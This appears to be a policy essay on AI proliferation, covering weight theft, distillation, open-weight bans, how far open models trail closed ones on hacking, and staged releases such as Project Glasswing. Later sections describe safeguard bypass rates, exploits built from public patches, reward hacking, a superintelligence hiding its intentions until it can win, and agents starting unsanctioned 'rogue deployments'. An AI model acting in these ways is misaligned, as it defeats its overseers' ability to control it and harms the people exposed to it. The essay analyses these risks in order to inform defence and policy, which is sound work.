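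Suppose ten developers have each built a similar model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone could publish, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.015 per cent. A single project deciding alone would have a 10 per cent chance of making the mistake, so with these numbers it is safer than ten developers acting separately but much less safe than ten that vote.

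The independence assumption matters a great deal. Real developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use many of the same tests. If a standard test misses a danger, they may all miss it. One simple way to model this is to suppose that in some share of cases all ten reach the same verdict, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that in the rest they judge independently.

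| How often all ten share one verdict | Chance of a mistaken release if any one can publish | Chance if six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 0.015% |
| In 10% of cases | 60% | 1% |
| In 50% of cases | 38% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because ten developers who always reach the same verdict are no more likely to release a model than one. But shared errors make a vote less reliable much faster than they weaken the curse. If the developers share a verdict in only a tenth of cases, the vote fails about seventy times as often as with full independence, although it still does much better than letting each developer act alone. A group that votes on releases should therefore include members who test models in different ways, since adding members who rely on the same test would achieve little.

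Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose nine of them each have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a model's danger, while the tenth hardly tests its models and has a 50 per cent chance. The average is less than 6 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them publishes is 54 per cent, almost entirely because of the tenth. Even perfect testing by the other nine would only reduce it to 50 per cent. Özcan and colleagues describe a situation like this, in which one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation after another has judged a similar one too dangerous.

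Real developers also decide at different times. Once one has published, the others can truthfully say that their own release adds little, so judging releases by their marginal risk turns one mistake into several. Developers that hold back have to decide again with every new model, and one wrong decision is enough to spread a dangerous capability.

The opposite of the curse occurs when every developer can veto a release. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly seeing danger, they would block a safe model 65 per cent of the time. Under the six-of-ten rule, they would block it less than 0.2 per cent of the time. But because the group can later release a model it wrongly blocked and cannot recall a dangerous one it published, it could reasonably require more than six votes for release.

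All this assumes that developers want the same thing. A company that publishes because it needs customers, or a government that wants others to depend on its models, may understand the danger and release a model anyway. Better information or discussion among developers would then change little, and only an enforceable rule would stop the release.

### Whether one project is easier to protect than several

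Weights that a developer keeps secret can still be stolen. Suppose three companies hold equally capable models and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. Merging the companies into one project would leave fewer targets, and would help prevent proliferation as long as the merged project's annual chance of theft stayed below 27 per cent.

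It is uncertain whether merging AI companies into one project would reduce the risk of theft. In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson distinguish weaknesses that increase with the number of projects from those that increase with the number of people and buildings. Three companies have three security systems that may fail, while a merged project has one. But if the merged project employed more people than the three companies combined, attackers would have more staff to bribe, trick or blackmail. The project would have more money for security and probably the government's help, but it would also provoke heavier attacks, which might come before its defences were ready.

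Hadshar and Davidson don't reach a firm view on which effect is larger, but they distinguish China from less capable thieves. Better security keeps out most criminals and smaller states, whatever their motives. China has the resources to respond with greater effort, and a single American project would give it more reason to do so. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China, the United States' main competitor, from getting it.

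Two incidents in autumn 2026 show where the defences of leading companies are weak. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, as TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The same month, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral had taken under twelve hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights or source code, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

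A merger wouldn't remove the weaknesses behind either incident. A single project would still rely on trusted engineers and software bought from outside. Government secrecy rules might have kept the device out of the room, but governments have also lost secrets to trusted insiders.

Neither incident exposed any weights, which is also reassuring. Weights are a single set of files, so a company can guard them more strictly than its payroll. They are also very large. Copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours, which gives a defender time to notice. But internal messages and recordings of executives may reveal how a company trains its models or who has access to them, and a competitor might value that information nearly as much as the weights.

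Theft spreads a capability less widely than publication does, at least at first. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it from everyone else. Criminals might sell it or post it online, and it would then be as hard to recall as a published model. A stolen model may also be more dangerous than any published one, because thieves can take an unreleased system before its developer has added safeguards. Some decentralised projects try to prevent theft by ensuring that no participant holds all the model's weights.

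### Distillation

A developer can imitate a stronger model without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The technique is legal in itself, and companies commonly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, but a customer can hide this by using many accounts.

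American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the company had built an internal platform for this. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web).

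Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, is among the sceptics, although his employer would benefit from the accusation. He wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Uren also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks people overstate distillation's effect and that it is shrinking as training methods change. One likely reason is that developers now rely more on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as programming exercises, which a model can practise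 without learning from another model's outputs.

K3 offers some evidence for both sides, since it did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so K3 would have learned little about hacking from those answers. If this is right, a closed developer's safeguards keep a skill from imitators as well as from ordinary users.

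Three months later K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33. Moonshot attributed the rise to security material and tasks in its own later training, and it achieved this score after removing such material. So even if Claude's answers gave K3 much of its general ability, Moonshot didn't need Claude's answers about hacking to build a model that was good at it. Classifiers can delay imitators from copying a dangerous skill, but probably not for long if they have enough computing power and a strong general model to start from. The evidence is indirect because outsiders don't know what either model learned from.

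A developer that wants to prevent distillation altogether must limit who can use its model. Anthropic's Mythos models, which only selected organisations can use, are much harder to copy than a model that anyone can rent. A single government project that sold no access would be even harder to imitate. But the public would then have no access to the best AI, which is one way Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project to concentrate power.

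Imitators also learn from published research, from engineers who change jobs, and sometimes just from the news that something is possible. A ban on distillation would not prevent any of this.

### Whether a ban on open weights could work

Every three to five months, the leading American laboratories or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models, according to a source close to the administration who spoke to the news site Axios and is cited by Uren. The proposal is vague, and the legal scholars and security researchers Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers begin *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) by asking what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

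A US ban on American developers publishing weights would change little about what criminals can download, because most of the best open-weight models come from China. It might also be unconstitutional, since the courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections however the courts rule.

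The US government could instead forbid Americans to use Chinese models. Companies would mostly obey, so a ban would make sense if the main danger were a hidden flaw in the Chinese models they install. But it would do almost nothing about proliferation, because criminals would ignore it and could get the same files from abroad. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objects that American start-ups and scientists regularly rely on open models, and it wants the government to regulate what people do with a model instead of the model itself.

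Export controls look more promising, but they are also hard to apply to anything already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule exempted published weights, so a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once it is public. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule in May 2025 and does not enforce it.

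Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Publication removes the most obvious one, the need to train the model. Only a few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and they need thousands of advanced chips that even fewer companies make. Running a published model as large as K3 still takes a group of data-centre chips, which users usually rent, so cloud companies could check who their customers are and look for signs of an attack. These checks don't cover smaller models, which run on hardware that people can own and become more capable each year.

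Chip controls are the oldest of these measures, and they evidently don't block every chip. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. If the accusation is true, Moonshot trained one of the best open models in the world despite the controls. The controls may still have an effect, since Moonshot might have trained a better model without them.

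China's government is best placed to restrict open weights, because it has authority over most of the important developers and can act before they publish. Baptista reports that its draft export rules of October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that look for software flaws. These rules could cover open weights, since publishing a strong general model can amount to exporting such a tool, as Moonshot's test scores show, though Beijing may not interpret them that way. Webster notes that a Chinese regulation on generative AI already commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis, which permits almost any decision. Uren doubts that a government so attached to control will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long.

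In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy argues for a less drastic measure, in which the United States would require safety tests of every model, foreign or domestic, and admit to its market only those that pass. People could still download a failed model elsewhere, but developers that wanted American customers would have a reason to test their models before publishing them, when they could still decide not to. Developers currently have the opposite incentive. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, even though nobody can withdraw them once they are published. The article attributes the omission partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies.

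A ban on publishing open weights would at best delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. It wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded, and as training became cheaper, more organisations would be able to build and publish the models it covered. It would also remove most of the protection that open weights offer against a concentration of power. The delay could still be worth having if governments used it to repair software or prepare for new diseases. To achieve it, the US and China would both have to enforce the ban and persuade countries such as France, home of the open-weight developer Mistral, to join them, because developers could publish the next model from any country that stayed out.

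## Attack, defence and the time defenders get

Delaying a dangerous capability helps only if defenders can use the time. A browser maker that learns of a flaw can send its users a repair within days. A health ministry may need a year to prepare for a new disease, and nobody can undo its spread. A four-month delay could be plenty for the browser maker but almost useless to the ministry.

### The offence–defence balance

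The offence–defence balance is the cost of doing a certain amount of harm relative to the cost of preventing it. If an attack costs $1,000 and stopping it costs $1 million, the attacker has the advantage. Capable AI makes both attack and defence cheaper, so publishing a model can shift the balance either way. The effect depends largely on how quickly the harm happens, whether anyone detects it, whether the victims can repair the weakness, whether investigators can tell who was responsible, and whether the damage is reversible.

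Software is fairly easy to repair after an attack. An intruder can copy a company's files in minutes and may go unnoticed for months, but once somebody finds the flaw, one team can write a fix, called a patch, and send it to every user. Backups can restore deleted files. But some damage is permanent. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and patients may die if a hospital loses its computers for a day.

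Software defenders may even gain as AI improves. A program has a finite number of flaws, and its maker can search the code before releasing it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the industry had so far fought attackers to a draw, aiming only to make attacks too expensive for most people. It thinks defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But other developers may lack Mozilla's skilled staff and focus on one main product, and its forecast depends on AI removing flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

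A contagious pathogen is much worse for the defender. People can pass on an infection before they feel ill, and doctors may need weeks to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak. Investigators may never find out who was responsible. Repair is slow too, because scientists have to design and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and nurses have to inject one person at a time. Masks and better ventilation work against many diseases at once, but somebody has to pay for them beforehand. The attacker's main handicap is needing materials and laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply by itself.

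### How far open-weight models trail

The open-weight lag is roughly how long defenders have between the day a closed model can do something dangerous and the day anyone can download a model that does it too. Estimates made in 2026 vary from about two to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI's four-month average comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published in May, notes that this lag was slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found the previous October. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores are uncertain. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 152, with a range of 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166.

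A model's average score over many skills is a weak guide to its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate result from October for cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar or shorter lag in July with an older model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight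 because it rests on fewer tests, and the network had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who doesn't mind failing often could run the DeepSeek model about seventy times for the price of one attempt with a closed model, so the practical gap is smaller than the lag in months suggests.

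Public tests can overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers may train on questions that are already online, or on very similar ones. A stricter method includes private questions and measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, the measured lag was four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers a model's scores.

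CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, also found a long lag in May, when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. Epoch's average for the same period was about four months, but Epoch tracks whichever open-weight model is leading, while CAISI judged a single model. On AISI's hacking tasks, the DeepSeek model was only five months behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag was 4.4 months.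 If closed models had been improving twice as fast, the same difference in ability would have been a lag of 2.2 months. The lag can therefore shrink without open-weight models getting closer in ability.

The newest figures, from 3 December, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

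In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index in June and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin didn't believe it, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks to judge models from all periods. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test no longer shows how far ahead the best one is.

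For hacking, it seems reasonable to plan on closed models leading open-weight ones by four to seven months. The lead could be shorter if open-weight developers specialise in hacking. It could also be longer after a sudden advance by closed models, because these methods can measure a lead only after somebody has caught up.

### Project Glasswing

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but a developer can give defenders the model sooner. If trusted defenders get it two months before the public and the lag is four months, they have six months to prepare.

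In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software first. Anthropic considered the model the first AI that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws.

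Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, so the head start lasted between four and five months. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Mozilla used its time well. Anthropic had already found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. After receiving Mythos Preview, Mozilla repaired 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

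Other software makers may struggle to match that pace. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, because few people had the skill. Now a maintainer, often a volunteer, receives many reports and has to confirm that each is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and release it. Then every user has to install it. *A year to fix security*, on jyn.dev, argues that AI can find and fix flaws fast enough and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

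Suppose a company needs one month to find a flaw, one to repair it and three to get the repair to its customers. A five-month head start over attackers is just enough. If the product is hospital equipment and installing the repair takes a year instead of three months, the equipment stays exposed for nine months after attackers get a comparable model. Finding the flaw in a day instead of a month would only cut that to about eight. For slow-moving organisations, money spent on faster installation would probably do more good than money spent on a better model.

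Glasswing was still better than releasing Mythos Preview to everybody in April, when attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws on the same day. Glasswing's success depends on how many dangerous flaws had been removed from the software people were running by the end of August, which the total of 10,000 doesn't measure. Staged access also lets the developer, or officials who influence its choices, decide who counts as a defender. A small hospital abroad is unlikely to get access, so it benefits only if somebody with access repairs the software it uses and the hospital then installs the repair.

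An open-weight developer can also stage a release, but only before it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards and to give selected security partners controlled access to the model. Two weeks may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is too short to repair a hospital network. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. A three-month delay would have given Z.ai's partners a more useful head start, and Z.ai could still have published the model afterwards.

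### Attacks built from published fixes

Repairs can also help attackers. A published fix contains clues to the flaw it removes, and users remain exposed until the fix reaches them. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test for Epoch AI of whether an open-weight model could do this. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing power for each. If a victim visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. None of the companies that hosted the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The $1,000 excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, and a real attacker would probably have to pay for some of that too, but a criminal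 group planning many attacks would only have to pay it once.

Attempts to attack Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and all failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

Anthropic had obtained similar results with a closed model. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and eight more from 21 Windows patches, although Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code. Keeping source code secret therefore gives limited protection. The Epoch result shows that a few months later, people could build such exploits with a model that no developer can switch off.

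Few organisations had used early access to Mythos Preview as energetically as Mozilla, which makes Firefox an awkward case for measuring defence by the number of fixes. When a programme produces hundreds of fixes, each one immediately gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the latest attacks relied on. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but the attacks took less than two days to build. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then getting them to users faster. Keeping fixes private is hard for open-source projects, whose contributors normally work in public.

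### Defenders with their own models

The July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights describes them as a defensive tool. Microsoft and the other signatories concede that modified copies of a published model are difficult to trace or reverse, but argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. The signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Mozilla also signed, although it had done its best work with a closed model.

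A defender has reasons to want a model of its own. Testing a network for weaknesses looks much like attacking it, so a closed model's safeguards may block the request. A hospital may not want to send details of its network to an outside company. A closed model can also become unavailable when the defender needs it, as Fable 5 did for every customer in June. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that summer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one such attack can fend off millions more.

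Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data and demands payment, can change tactics in a week, and a hospital can't. This is a serious problem for the letter's argument, because if both sides receive the same model on the same day, the advantage goes to whoever can act on its answers sooner. When the defender has old equipment and few technical staff, that is usually the attacker. The letter is more convincing about capable defenders whom closed developers turn away. Security firms could also use open-weight models to protect many small clients, so that each hospital wouldn't need to run a model itself.

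Anthropic did not sign. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the dispute as one between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both have money at stake. Anthropic says it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this position ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

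Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, answered Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, he noted that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he thought this weakened the case for a ban. This is some evidence, since a wave of disasters would have been hard to miss, but it is weaker than it sounds. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers, unlike a customer of a closed developer, leaves no records for the developer to search. Careful attackers might also spend the first month breaking in quietly.

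By the end of the month, Lambert had doubts. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a "Black October" of critical flaws found in widely used software, including GitLab, a service where programmers store code. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, because people were rushing to make repairs. But he also expected the steep rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. The strain on these teams could equally mean that flaws are being found faster than people can repair them.

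### Waiting for the first small disaster

Alexander accepts much of the danger but still doesn't want to ban open weights now. He argues that people hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after a small one. He wants campaigners to save their influence for dangers that it would be too late to stop after the first small disaster. He thinks this describes a takeover by superintelligent AI, but not hacking. Criminals may do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses. Or defenders might cope without a ban, and people would then keep the freedom to own their AI.

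He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and ban everything.

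An early test of the claim about hacking came in late October 2026, when the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions, a loss on the scale Alexander had imagined. But a theft from an exchange isn't by itself evidence that open-weight models were involved, and Lambert considers the industry a poor indicator of new harm because it has a very long history of hacks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro days later, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, though a few weeks is too short a time to rule out a reaction. Still, a disaster can prompt a ban on open weights only if people trace it to them, and private copies make that difficult.

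Alexander may also be too pessimistic about acting early. The US government's June order against Fable 5 was clumsy, but it came before anyone had reported harm from the model. And reactions to small disasters are less reliable than he suggests. After SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003, several Asian governments prepared for the next coronavirus, but most Western ones did fairly little.

His argument is weakest where he assumes that biological harm will increase gradually. This is plausible for his own examples, anthrax, ricin and botulinum, which don't pass readily from person to person, so an attack that is twice as effective has about twice as many victims. But if each patient with a contagious disease infects 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about five cases for every person originally infected. If each infects 1.6 others, it keeps growing until immunity or public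 health measures stop it. A twofold improvement can therefore turn a handful of cases into an epidemic, with no medium-sized disaster in between to serve as a warning. The median has a similar weakness, because it would still be zero if 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people.

Alexander considers timing the strongest objection to his own argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold one. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings, or three years if the danger doubles every four months and nine months if it doubles every month. If attacks that investigators can link to AI happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of getting no warning is about 22 per cent over three years and 69 per cent over nine months. Alexander expects AI to make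 attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. At one a year, the chances fall to 5 and 47 per cent. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that his argument depends on either slow progress or frequent failed attacks.

He replies that hacking alone will probably alarm governments enough. A general ban on open weights would cover biology too. But governments could easily respond with measures that apply only to hacking, such as patching faster or removing security material from training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither measure would make a model less useful to someone working on a disease.

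The warning also has to come before the dangerous model is released, because a ban can't recall published weights. Waiting for small disasters is a defensible risk with software, since the usual response to an attack is a repair that protects everyone who installs it. For contagious diseases, developers and governments would have to rely on tests done before release and on defences that work against many diseases. Even the most generous estimate of the lag, ten months, is too short to build those defences, since a new vaccine factory takes longer than that to plan, build and staff.

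## Losing control of AI systems with one project or many

An AI system may do serious harm that nobody wanted, even if no hacker or terrorist misuses it, and its developer may be unable to stop it. With more developers, somebody is more likely to build such a system, but there are also more people with capable AI of their own who might notice the system and stop it.

### Five projects with a 5 per cent risk each

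Suppose every project that builds very advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of producing a system it can't control. With one project, the risk of catastrophe is then 5 per cent. With five, it could be much higher or somewhat lower, depending on whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe and whether the projects tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five projects each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI system. If any one failure is fatal and the failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95 to the power of five, or about 77 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe is 23 per cent. If all five share the same flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the risk is 5 per cent, as with one project. If failures are independent but the other projects can contain one runaway system, a catastrophe takes at least two failures, and the risk falls to 2.3 per cent.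 Five projects are then safer than one, because a single project has no comparable project to contain its system if it loses control.

Real developers probably share some flaws but not all. The middle row of the table shows the case where the five projects succeed or fail together half the time and independently the other half.

| How often the five share one result | Risk if any one failure is fatal | Risk if the others can contain one failure |
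|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% | 2.3% |
| In half of cases | 14% | 3.6% |
| Always | 5% | 5% |

Projects that share flaws are more likely to fail together. This leaves fewer separate chances of a failure, which lowers the risk if any single failure would be fatal. But if a sound project could contain another's failure, shared flaws raise the risk, because there may be no sound project left.

Containment might also work only some of the time. Assuming failures are independent, five projects are safer than one only if the others can stop a single runaway system at least 87 per cent of the time. The threshold is about 68 per cent for three projects and 50 per cent for two, so a second project is much easier to justify than a fifth.

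The number of projects can be a misleading guide to the risk of losing control, because each project builds many systems. One project that builds five systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control, has the same overall risk as five projects that each build one such system. The chance for each system also varies. It may rise if competing projects race and have less time for safety work, or if a single project has fewer outside critics.

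### One bad apple or one good apple

In an online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper on a single Western project, the commenter who had seen no race to the top on safety compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs. One bad draw could be catastrophic, so he wanted as few draws as possible. His argument holds even if all developers judge the risk correctly, whereas the unilateralist's curse depends on their judging it differently.

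He assumed that an AI trying to destroy or subdue humanity would usually beat an equally well-equipped AI trying to protect it. People die easily and can't be restored, and an attacker could force some of them to cooperate by threatening their families. If he is right, building a safe AI three months before somebody else builds a dangerous one gains little. Most of the defences he thought would work, such as controlling who may use the largest computers, seem to be forms of centralisation. He preferred one tightly controlled process that inspects each new system and uses the safe ones for research on making later ones safer.

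One of the paper's authors answered that a single responsible laboratory might reduce the risk by changing what all the others do. The commenter gave a 75 per cent chance that the risk would change meaningfully if a laboratory solved alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend, and shared the solution. He put the chance at 30 per cent if a laboratory produced convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, and at 20 per cent if it proved that careful development can succeed commercially.

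The author also compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of having solved it. He expected the five projects to do better because the two safe ones could oppose the three unsafe ones, whereas the single project has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe with nothing comparable to oppose it. His preference therefore depends on the safe projects being able to contain the unsafe ones. If any unsafe project is fatal, the five projects are certain to end in disaster, and the single project is clearly better.

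He thought the good apple wins by a large margin now and for the next few years, but accepted that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

The dispute is partly about what "centralised" means. The paper uses the word only for development in which one project does all the pretraining, while the commenter would also apply it to rules that decide who may train which models and when. Both positions could probably accommodate several projects under a regulator that can stop any of them.

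Three kinds of evidence would help settle the rest. Researchers could give one AI a hostile aim in a simulated network, give other AIs equal resources to stop it, and measure how often the defenders win. They could also record how long other developers take to adopt a safety method after one publishes it. If adoption takes two years but competitors match the leader's capabilities in four months, the method will usually spread too late. Finally, an outside body could run the same tests on several companies' unreleased models to see whether they fail in the same ways. However, results from current models might not apply to AI much more capable than people, which is where the two sides disagree most.

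Scott Alexander's essay on open weights at Astral Codex Ten supports the view that other projects could contain a misaligned AI. He writes that if closed models were aligned and open ones dangerous, the closed models' lead of about six months would give them time to warn people and prepare. But he also says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the closed models may not be aligned either. He expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is ready to win, in which case the other projects might have capable AI but no reason to use it until it was too late.

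### Shared flaws

If five companies all work in the same way, their attempts are not independent. The leading developers train broadly similar models on much of the same public text, then improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. One known fault of this method is reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. A company can fix individual cases, but every company that uses the method has to deal with the fault.

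In early 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This suggests a weakness across the industry. But METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whether the danger was the same at each.

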